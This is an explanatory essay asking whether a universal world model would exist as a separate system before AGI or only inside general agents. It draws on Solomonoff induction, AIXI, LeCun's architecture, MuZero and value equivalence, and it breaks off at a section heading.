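# Would a universal world model exist as a separate system before AGI, or only inside general agents?

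## What a world model is, and the two views of how a universal one would arise

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action. Existing ones cover environments such as a video game or a computer's command line. Some researchers hope for a universal world model, a single model that predicts both physical and social events and doesn't have to be rebuilt for each new field. There are two views of how such a model would arise. On the stand-alone view, people could build and use it as a separate system before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does about the full range of human cognitive work. On the component view, knowledge that broad will exist only inside general agents, which are systems that pursue many different goals over many steps in varied environments.

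### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel from the mail room to an office, and two corridors lead there. The short one takes 40 seconds, but cleaning carts block it 30% of the time. The long one takes 60 seconds, and carts block it 5% of the time. When a cart is in the way, the robot waits two minutes for someone to move it.

The *state* is the whole situation at a given moment: where the robot is and where the carts are. The robot observes only part of it, since it can't see down either corridor from the mail room. An *action* is anything the robot can do, here entering one corridor or the other. The *transition function*, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. For this robot it fits in four rows:

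| Action | What happens | Probability | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | Clear run | 0.70 | 40 s |
| Short corridor | Cart in the way | 0.30 | 160 s |
| Long corridor | Clear run | 0.95 | 60 s |
| Long corridor | Cart in the way | 0.05 | 180 s |

A world model is a learned approximation of such a table, usually held in the weights of a neural network. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action based on its goal and what it has observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), where h is the history of observations and actions so far and g is the goal. An *agent* is the whole system that observes, acts and pursues the goal.

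One way to deliver the parcel is to add a *planner*, a procedure that runs each possible action through the world model and compares the results. The short corridor takes 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 160 = 76 seconds on average, and the long one takes 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 180 = 66 seconds, so the planner sends the robot down the long one. In a bigger building, it would compare whole sequences of turns, carry out only the first turn, then look and plan again, so that new observations keep correcting the model's errors.

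A second robot lacks the table and starts with no information about carts. It tries each corridor many times and keeps a running average of the delivery times. The averages settle near 76 and 66 seconds (it takes roughly 150 runs down each corridor to tell a ten-second gap from chance), and from then on this robot also goes the long way. It has learned this habit by storing only two averages, with no record of how often a cart blocks a corridor. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a reward, without an explicit model of the environment.

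Both robots behave identically until something changes. Suppose the parcel has to reach a courier who leaves in 50 seconds. The short corridor meets that deadline 70% of the time, and the long one never does. The planner can work this out from the same four rows, so it switches to the short corridor at once. The habit-driven robot keeps taking the long corridor and misses the courier every time until somebody retrains it. A model that serves goals its builders didn't anticipate is useful on its own, which is much of the appeal of the stand-alone view. The drawback is that a planner also acts on the model's errors.

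### From Craik to the revival of 2025 and 2026

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, but the method didn't scale to more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, arguing that "the world is its own best model."

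Learned world models replaced hand-coded ones. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber explored training one neural network to predict an environment and so help a second network act in it. The idea drew wide attention again with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which split an agent into three parts. A vision network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, a memory network predicts the next list from the current one and the action taken, and a small controller picks the action.

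They trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 recorded runs of a car-racing game, played by an agent that acted at random. Only the controller had access to the game's reward, and it had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.8 million in the other two parts combined. The full agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to solve the game and the previous best of 838. Without the memory network's predictions, the controller scored 632.

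In their other experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside the memory network's predictions, with no access to the real game. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing, which worked only because the model was wrong. With the randomness of the predictions set very low, the agent survived 2,086 time steps in the predicted game but 193 in the real one, a bit worse than random play. Raising the randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, and at the best setting the agent lasted 1,092 steps in the real game.

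Either side of the dispute could cite this work as support. The world model in the racing game was a separate network with no goal of its own, and it learned from recordings, but it covered only one game. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder environments to require a loop in which the agent explores, the model learns from what the agent finds, and the agent improves in turn, because an agent can reach some parts of a difficult world only once it is skilled enough.

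In 2025 and 2026, many researchers and investors returned to the idea of world models. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a doctoral student at Brown University who quit in the eighth year of studying language models to found a world-model company. The article also quotes Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calling "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today." Yann LeCun, whose own company is discussed below, calls it a buzzword.

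The survey *World Models* (2026), which shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, finds no accepted definition of the term. People apply it to video generators that take no action as input, to language models, and to simulators in medicine and climate science. The survey proposes distinguishing *predictive world models*, which forecast future states conditioned on actions, from *generative world simulators*, which produce realistic footage and may give no control over it. The question of a universal model concerns the predictive kind. In LeCun's definition, as reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), a world model takes the current state of the world and an action you imagine taking, and predicts the state that results.

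### Why some people call a language model a world model

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Although next-token prediction isn't explicitly about the world, text is full of accounts of what people did and what happened next, and predicting those accounts well requires some understanding of consequences.

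The mail-room robot makes this concrete. Write out its logs as text: goal, observation, action, next observation, and so on. Where the next entry is "entered the short corridor", the network has to predict an action, so it is learning a policy (that of whoever produced the logs). Where the next entry is "cart in the way", it has to predict a consequence, and a good predictor will give that about 30%. It has then learned a row of the transition function. Zhu puts it as a factorisation, with o′ for the next observation:

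p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g)

The network learns to predict the left side, which is an action together with its result. On the right, the first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. One network with one training objective can learn both, and it does not have to store them in separate weights.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He also rejected the idea that a system trained this way could at best match people, though he doubted that this exact paradigm would be the final form of AGI. Others have applied this idea. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes *RAP*, a 2023 method that treats a language model's reasoning as planning on an internal world model. More recently, in *Qwen-AgentWorld*,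 the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models specifically to be world models, using more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of computer environment. For example, given a terminal command, the model predicts what the terminal will print.

The quality of the world model inside an ordinary language model is a separate question. Zhu cautions that a network can produce plausible sequences and still mispredict the effect of an unfamiliar action, or lose accuracy over a long chain of steps. Quanta Magazine reported that the language models of the time appeared to learn "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that don't form a coherent whole.

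### The stand-alone view

LeCun is the most prominent person building a world model as a separate system. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company grew out of an internal Meta project that had Mark Zuckerberg's support until Meta shifted its priorities to catching up with competitors. In March 2026, when AMI was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers.

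The phrase "universal world model" comes from that month's press coverage. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, says AMI is developing one as the basis for a generally intelligent system, with no date for the first release. The company's own statement of aims is more guarded and does not use the word "universal". AMI Labs describes models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, ignore unpredictable details, and forecast the results of actions, so that a system can plan within safety limits.

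LeCun's ambition is still broad, though limited to physical systems. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him saying that AMI builds "generic foundation models" for any situation where an intelligent system has to "run something physical." The applications AMI names are industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care, and do not include elections or markets.

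LeCun complains that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. According to Observer, he told an audience in June 2026 that better language models might be one path forward but "kind of a slow way", and that world models could perhaps go "all the way to human intelligence". But at Brown he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path.

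The stand-alone view is only that, before AGI, a universal world model with no goals of its own could be trained, stored and used apart from any one agent. It doesn't depend on LeCun's company or on his design, in which the world model is one module of a larger agent. The universal model could be a language model, a video model or something nobody has built yet.

### The component view

The component view is based on what the largest laboratories are doing. They are training agents, and proponents of this view claim that they will reach general agents directly, with world knowledge developing inside those agents. Quanta Magazine describes Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that a world model will form by itself in a network that trains on enough video, simulation and other data besides text. In Google's plan, the world model and the agent are one system. The company wrote in *Our vision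 for building a universal AI assistant* that it was extending Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, to become a "world model" that can make plans, as a step toward an assistant that acts for its user on any device.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025, he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. His confidence has grown partly because of progress with agents, and he has called today's agents a practice run for AGI. If he is right, a general agent could arrive before anyone finishes a separate universal world model, and by then there might be little reason to finish one.

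That last step is an inference that neither Google nor Hassabis draws in those statements. Google also builds separate simulators such as Genie 4, which generates interactive worlds and which the company presents as a place to train agents, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*. The Qwen Team tried both arrangements, using their world model as a separate simulator where other agents could practice and as the starting point for an agent. Agents improved either way. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls world models and agents "closely coupled" because agents need predictions and the models improve with the experience agents collect, but it also holds that a world model's value extends beyond any single agent.

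### How both could be wrong, and the words that decide it

Other outcomes are possible. AGI might arrive as a general agent that calls on hundreds of specialist predictors, such as one for weather and another for protein shapes, with no universal model inside it or anywhere else. Or a universal model might exist as a separate system, but only because AGI systems built it afterwards, which would refute the component view without confirming the stand-alone one.

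The answer also depends on how four terms are defined, including "complete" and "universal". In a strict sense, a complete model predicts everything that happens, at every level of detail. The robot's table fails this test because it doesn't show who left the cart there. In a working sense, which a model might actually meet, a model is complete if there is no important field in which a specialist predictor does clearly better. "Universal" can also mean different things. A model of anything physical would satisfy a factory engineer but be no use to a finance minister.

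The robot's table is separate in the sense that another robot with a different goal could use a copy of it, whereas the habit's two averages serve only the goal that produced them. A language model that holds a policy and a world model in the same weights does not fit either description neatly.

Whether a universal world model would come before AGI also depends on whose AGI forecast one uses. A model finished in 2030 would come a year or two after AGI by Hassabis's current estimate, but before AGI by LeCun's.

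## What "universal" and "complete" can mean, and the limits on any predictor

The completeness of a world model can be measured in five ways, and a model can be complete in one and full of gaps in another. *Fields covered* are the subjects the model makes predictions about, such as weather, traffic or elections. *Level of detail* is how fine those predictions are, such as whether they cover rain over a county or rain on one street. *Time horizon* is how far ahead the predictions are still more accurate than a guess from long-run averages. A model may also predict the results of *actions not taken*, such as what would have happened if a city had closed a road. It may or may not include *its own effects*, which are the changes that happen when people read its predictions and act on them.

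Three familiar kinds of model come out very differently:

| Measure | Weather model | Driving simulator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields covered | The atmosphere | Roads and the traffic on them | Almost anything people write about |
| Level of detail | Averages over areas kilometres wide | Single cars and pedestrians, as a camera would show them | Whatever words convey, so coarse on shapes and forces |
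| Time horizon | About two weeks for day-by-day weather | Seconds to minutes | No fixed limit, but errors build up over long chains of steps |
| Actions not taken | Very few | Steering and braking by the simulated car | Any that a user can describe, with uneven reliability |
| Own effects | No, and the omission costs almost nothing | No | Only if a user asks, though many people act on its answers |

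A weather model can leave out nearly everything because, as Zhu illustrates with atmospheric models, a model only has to capture the properties its purpose requires. A driving simulator handles actions well but covers a narrow domain. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) credit Wayve's GAIA-2 with impressive results across varying weather, lighting and geography but find systems of this kind too closely tied to their own domains. A language model covers by far the most fields of the three, but it is the hardest to trust in any one of them.

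### Solomonoff induction, an ideal universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that is universal in the exact sense that, given enough data, it learns any pattern a computer program could produce. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains the method and is sceptical about how much anyone has gained from it.

The data are a string of 0s and 1s, as any digital file already is. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the string comes from, and it has four steps:

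1. List every program that some fixed general-purpose computer can run.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs count for more.
3. Throw out every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1 next. The shares are the predicted probabilities.

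In symbols, with x for the data so far and M(x) for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

Suppose for illustration that only four programs exist, with these made-up lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 4 bits | 128/2048 | 00000000… |
| Repeat 01 forever | 6 bits | 32/2048 | 01010101… |
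| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 10 bits | 2/2048 | 01010111… |
| Repeat 0101011 forever | 11 bits | 1/2048 | 01010110… |

The first bit of data is 0, which fits all four programs. The program that prints only 0s has most of the weight, so the predictor gives another 0 a probability of 128/163, or 79%. The second bit is 1, which rules out that program. The next four bits, 0101, fit all three remaining programs. Their predictions for the seventh bit differ, and the predictor gives 0 a probability of 32/35, or 91%, because the simple alternating program outweighs the two more elaborate ones. If the seventh bit is 0, only the alternating program is left.

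The full method's predictions can be scored by *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability a prediction gave to the bit that occurred. A 50/50 guess has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Sterkenburg shows that, on any data, the total loss of a weighted mixture of this kind exceeds that of any member by at most −log₂ of that member's weight. The alternating rule has weight 1/64, so somebody who knew it from the start would finish at most 6 bits ahead of the mixture, however long the string.

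### Why nobody can run it

Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can tell them apart from programs that are just slow. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, and it means nobody can calculate the weights exactly. Running the programs for longer eventually brings the prediction closer to its true value, but you can never tell how close it is.

Stopping each program after a set number of steps makes the predictor computable, but it is then no longer universal. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's forecast at each step and output a bit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The resulting sequence is a computable pattern that the predictor never learns.

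Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that these troubles come from infinite sets, which the real world may not contain. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, and Hibbard proposes modelling it with programs that have a fixed memory limit. This removes the halting problem, but the search is still impractical because the number of candidate programs doubles with each added bit of length.

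Some researchers treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that real systems approach as computing power grows. Sterkenburg doubts that approximating it means much. Program lengths depend on which general-purpose computer you pick, and for any predictor ever built, some choice of computer makes it count as an approximation of the ideal. Calling a language model an approximate Solomonoff predictor therefore doesn't show which fields it handles well. Every predictor that runs on a real computer has biases that suit some kinds of data and not others, and it is more useful to find out which kinds those are.

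### AIXI adds an action-chooser

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent built around it. The programs now take the agent's actions as input and print what the agent would observe, including a reward. Their weights still depend on length, and the agent still throws out any program that its experience contradicts. A separate step then chooses the action. In simplified form, it scores each plan like this:

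value of a plan = sum, over the remaining programs, of (weight of the program) × (total reward it predicts for the plan)

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again, much as the mail-room planner does. For that robot, the programs would be competing theories about the cleaning carts, and a new deadline would change only how the agent scores the outcomes those programs predict. So in theory, the world model and the agent are clearly separate.

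This supports the stand-alone view less than it might seem to. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI is not computable either. AIXI therefore shows that the division makes sense, but not that anyone could build the predictor first. The guarantee also covers only the data that arrive, so even an ideal predictor can stay wrong about actions that nobody has tried. If the robot never enters the long corridor, for example, the predictor never receives evidence against wrong theories about that corridor.

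### What Legg proved about computable predictors

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses an argument like Putnam's to show how long a good predictor must be. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The program for that sequence is barely longer than the predictor, since it only has to run the predictor and flip the answer. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long, and predictors of roughly that length do exist. Choosing bits at random doesn't help, because a sequence can then hold the predictor to about the accuracy of coin flips.

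A powerful predictor therefore can't be short and elegant. Legg also proved that beyond a point he put at around n = 1,000, no mathematical proof can establish that a given predictor has this power. Anyone who wants a very general predictor has to find it largely by experiment, which is roughly how companies develop large neural networks.

These theorems are about sequences that take an enormous amount of computing to produce. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, so Legg's results don't count against a universal model of ordinary events. But his short predictor is impractical, because it tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. Predicting the 51st bit takes about 5 × 10^30 steps, or about 160,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. Time and data limit real predictors long before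 computability does.

The results also don't support one view over the other. Legg noted that they apply to agents that learn from rewards too, because such agents also have to predict.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI both stand outside the world they predict, but a real predictor runs on a computer inside it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that this alone rules out infallible prediction. The argument comes down to a trick question that a machine must answer by 11 o'clock: "At noon, will it be true that you did not answer yes?" Whether the machine answers yes or no, it is wrong. It would still fail with a faster computer, in a simpler universe without chaos or quantum randomness, or with the right answer already in its program.

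A second theorem rules out two predictors that are each infallible about the other, as long as setting up one doesn't restrict how the other can be set up. Wolpert (2017) illustrates this in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* with Bob and Alice, who must answer at the same time. Bob must say whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice must say whether Bob is answering no. They can't both be right. If two rival banks each owned a universal model, at least one of the models would sometimes be wrong about the other.

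Both theorems rule out only a guarantee of being right about everything. They don't rule out a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time. For any single quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, Wolpert's mathematics allows a device that always gets it right. He remarked himself that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible one. Of the five measures, the theorems bear on the model's own effects. Similarly, an everyday forecast can change what it forecasts, as when predicting a bank run helps cause one. A later section covers those cases.

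Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment can't hold an exact model of that environment, because the model would have to include the agent in full detail and be as big as the whole agent. The same limit applies to a stand-alone model in a data centre, which is also part of the world.

### The "big world" argument

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton take the point about size further. Javed's "big world hypothesis", as Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised it from his talk, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton's main argument is that bigger computers won't close that gap, because the world grows more complex as computing power does. If the mail room bought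 ten learning robots in place of one, each would have a better model but also nine more unpredictable things to predict.

Lewandowski and colleagues tried to formalize this idea mathematically. They describe an unbounded world of identical cells that follow a local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares that can run any computer program. An agent in such a world is a pattern that occupies a finite number of cells, so the world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could have.

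That last result depends on the agent's task. The paper measures success by "interactivity", on which an agent scores well by behaving in ever more complex ways that its past experience still makes predictable. An agent that stops learning is bound to fall behind on this measure, but a robot that carries parcels around an unchanging building could stop learning and still do its job just as well.

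*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more hopeful platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). Under this second hypothesis, as models grow and have to solve more tasks, fewer internal models work for all of them, so different systems should converge on the same picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained inside such a model could be deployed directly in the real world.

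The two ideas conflict less than they appear to. Large models could converge on a shared account of gravity, traffic and grief even if none of them can predict next month's traffic in detail. If Javed and Sutton are even partly right, a universal model that nobody updates will become less accurate. This gives the component view a modest advantage, since agents collect new data where it matters as they work. The advantage isn't decisive, because the developers of a separate model could retrain it on the agents' logs.

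### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown from e₀ to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

If d is two days, making your measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in precision adds less time than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks.

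Xing and colleagues rightly conclude that no model can make exact long-range predictions of a chaotic system, but that coarser properties often stay predictable. A forecaster can't tell you the weather on 14 July next year but can tell you that it will probably be warmer than in January. The further ahead a model predicts in a chaotic system, the less detail it can get right, so a good model has to use the level of detail that suits the question.

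Their other example, the direction of price movements in financial markets, is less convincing. If a model could reliably predict that a share would rise tomorrow, traders with the model would buy the share today.

### Xing and colleagues' standard: all actionable possibilities

Since no model can predict everything, a universal model needs some principle for what to leave out. Xing and colleagues propose that a world model should aim at "simulating all actionable possibilities of the real world for purposeful reasoning and acting". Their list of what it should simulate includes how machines run, how heat and pain feel, what other people intend, how a military campaign might unfold, and how organisms evolve.

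They also offer a design, PAN (for Physical, Agentic and Nested), and use a mountaineering expedition as the motivating case. PAN would have three main parts:

- An *encoder* turns sights, sounds, temperature and other signals into an estimate of the current state. Some of that estimate is in discrete tokens, such as words, and some is in continuous numbers.
- A *predictor* takes the state and a proposed action and produces the next state. A language model handles slow, abstract matters like the choice of route, and a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) handles fast physical detail like a slipping foothold. A learned switch decides how to combine them.
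- A *decoder* turns the predicted state back into sights, sounds or text, so that training can compare the prediction with what really happened.

Xing and colleagues disagree with LeCun mainly about the decoder. LeCun's models predict an abstract summary of the next observation and never reconstruct the observation. Xing and colleagues prove that such a model can score perfectly without learning anything, by giving every observation the same summary and predicting that summary every time. Designers of these models add extra terms to the training objective to prevent this, but Xing and colleagues consider those terms hard to tune. They also prove that a model with a decoder can always improve on this trivial solution. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that the model will learn the right things.

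PAN's parts would first be trained separately, each on data that suits it, and then joined. For example, no one has video of every kind of alpine climb, but guidebooks describe routes, and indoor footage shows how to grip a hold.

The paper's one result with "completeness" in its name shows that, for any margin of error, some language with a finite vocabulary and sentences of limited length can give different descriptions to any two recordings that differ by more than that margin. Lengthening the sentences is a much more efficient way to achieve this than enlarging the vocabulary. The result answers a worry that words are too crude to describe the physical world, but it covers only what a model can describe. A model that could perfectly describe every possible future could still be wrong about which one will happen.

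"All actionable possibilities" has a serious weakness as a standard for a universal model, because what counts as actionable depends on the agent and its goal. The texture of the snow matters to a climber choosing a foothold but not to the same climber choosing a route, and an interest rate matters to neither decision. For one agent with one goal, the standard would greatly reduce what a model has to cover. (A later section discusses value equivalence, an extreme version in which a model has to be right only about what affects the agent's rewards.) But a universal model has to serve every agent and every goal, so it can safely leave out very little.

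PAN is designed to simulate only the detail that a given question needs, when it needs it. That is a sensible way to build a model, but it provides no test of success. The paper doesn't list the possibilities a model must handle or specify how accurate it must be, and it leaves PAN's results to a separate publication. The standard can guide designers, but it can't settle whether a universal world model exists.

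### Measuring the working sense

All these limits apply equally to a separate model and to a general agent. Both run on computers inside the world, face chaos, and are smaller than what they predict. Neither can be strictly complete, so the two sides can only be arguing about completeness in the working sense, which means that no specialist predictor does clearly better in any important field.

To test whether a model is universal in this sense, people would first agree on a list of important fields and the best specialist in each. The universal model and the specialist would then get the same information and the same deadline, and both would predict events that haven't happened yet, so neither could have seen the answers in training. Log loss can score both. If it rains on a day when the specialist gave rain 80% and the universal model gave it 70%, the universal model scores log₂(0.8/0.7),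 or 0.19 bits, worse. The average gap over many days measures how much worse the universal model is, and the model passes if that gap stays within an agreed margin in every field. The test should also cover several time horizons and levels of detail, because a model could match the specialist on tomorrow's rain but not on next week's.

A program that merely blends specialists would pass this test. By the guarantee described above, a mixture that starts 1,000 specialists with equal weights does at most about 10 bits worse in total than the best of them, on any data. But "universal" means one model that nobody has to rebuild for each field. The test therefore needs some fields that nobody anticipated when the model was trained, such as a new disease or a newly opened market. In those fields, the fair comparison is with a specialist built from the same early data.

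Forecasting alone can't test the remaining measures. *Agentic World Modeling* names four abilities that separate a world model from an ordinary predictor: chaining many steps, changing its prediction when the action changes, respecting the rules of the field, and staying useful while an agent acts on its output. Testing predictions about actions requires cases where someone intervened and recorded the result. Finished but unpublished randomised trials would be ideal. To test whether a model accounts for the effects of its own forecasts, you could publish a random half of them, keep the other half secret, and compare the accuracy of the two halves.

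The list of fields is the hardest part to settle, because the people writing it could reasonably disagree about what is important. A model might pass a factory engineer's test years before any model passes a finance minister's.

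## When a world model counts as separate from an agent

Even if a model passed such a test in every field, it might not be obvious which view was right. Many real systems mix prediction and action so closely that people could argue for years about whether the model is separate or part of an agent.

### Four tests of separateness

The definition of a stand-alone world model breaks down into four tests:

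1. *Objective.* Did its developers train it to predict correctly, and not just to help an agent succeed?
2. *Weights.* If you deleted the part of the network that chooses actions, would the world model still run?
3. *Interface.* Can other people or agents give it a situation and an action, and get back a prediction they can use?
4. *Goals.* Do its predictions stay the same whatever outcome anybody wants?

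The mail-room robot's table of corridors passes all four tests, but a system can pass some and fail others. Engineers might train a robot to predict camera footage as well as to move, then remove the prediction part to save computing time. That world model had its own objective, but nobody can query it now. A company might keep a neutral simulator on a private server for one product. The simulator would fail only the interface test, and only because of a business decision. A market forecaster could have its own weights and a public website but fail the goals test because its owner trained it to persuade customers to buy.

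On paper, AIXI's predictor and action-chooser are cleanly separate. The designs that people have tried to build are harder to classify.

### LeCun's 2022 architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed an agent made of six modules. *Perception* estimates the current state. The *actor* proposes a sequence of actions, and the *world model* predicts the states that would follow. The *cost* module assigns each predicted state a single number for how bad it is for the agent. Part of this cost is hard-wired, for things like pain and hunger, and part comes from a trained critic that estimates future costs. *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs, and the *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The actor adjusts its proposal to minimize the predicted cost, carries out the first action, and starts again.

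The world model passes the fourth test because the goals are all in the cost module. It also passes the first. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) want its representation to be independent of any task. They expect it to learn mainly by self-supervision, which means hiding part of the data, such as the next moments of a video, and training the network to fill it in. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun described how people could use a predictive model for many purposes by specifying a result, such as a chemical compound with a certain property, and searching for the intervention that the model predicts will produce it. The same method could help treat patients or control a factory.

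Three details make the world model less separate from the agent. Its predictions are in an internal code, so an outsider would also need the matching perception module to use them. The configurator adjusts the world model's parameters for each task. And LeCun's design sends the cost signal, which measures the agent's discomfort, back through the world model "for planning, reasoning, and learning." In planning, the actor uses the signal only to adjust its proposal. But if engineers also used it to update the world model's weights, the agent's discomfort would start to influence what the model predicts.

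Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out how to build and train the configurator, so the proposal leaves open how separate its world model would be. LeCun guesses that each animal's brain has a single world-model engine, which it reconfigures for every task. This is closer to the component view, since the engine would be something like a universal model inside an agent.

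### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a world model that is much harder to detach. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, didn't give it the rules of any game. It has three networks:

- The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
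- The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The third reads a hidden state and outputs promising moves and a *value*, which is an estimate of the total reward still to come.

A search procedure uses these networks to look ahead, running 800 simulations for each move in a board game. Training compares the model's predictions over five steps with what happened and corrects errors in the rewards, values and suggested moves. It doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the real board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, a predecessor that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best earlier system without a world model in 42 of 57 Atari games.

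Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model like this can work. To score an action, a planner adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might follow. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, that is:

score of a in s = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Here r is the reward, v is the value of a state, and the sum is over every possible next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if, for every policy and value function in the set, they give the same result when this calculation is averaged over the actions the policy would take. The models can differ in p as long as the differences cancel out.

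A world with two states is enough to see this. An office has a lamp on a motion sensor, and the lamp is either on or off. At each step a robot can deliver a parcel for 10 points or wait for none. It has six steps left, so whichever state comes next, the five remaining steps are worth 50 points. The building manager, who pays for electricity, loses 4 points if the lamp is on next. The robot's model is badly wrong about the lamp:

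| Action | Real chance lamp is on next | Model's chance | Robot's score, by either | Manager's real expected loss | Manager's loss, by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The robot's scores are exactly right, so it delivers the parcel, which is its best action. But the manager can't use the same model, because it shows no difference between the two actions even though one costs nine times as much as the other.

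Only a model with the right probability, 0.9, gives the manager's true loss of 3.6 points for a delivery, so adding the manager's goal rules out every wrong model of the lamp. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, as you add policies and value functions, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the true one is left. A universal model therefore can't use the simplification that makes MuZero efficient, and neither can a single agent if its goals are varied enough.

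MuZero's model is hard to reuse even in another agent playing the same game. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simple games. The model's value predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero can still plan with the model because its search favours the moves its own policy suggests, for which the model is more accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of training such models doesn't always recover the correct values. So MuZero's world model has its own weights but fails the other three tests.

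### Language models, and simulators that they steer

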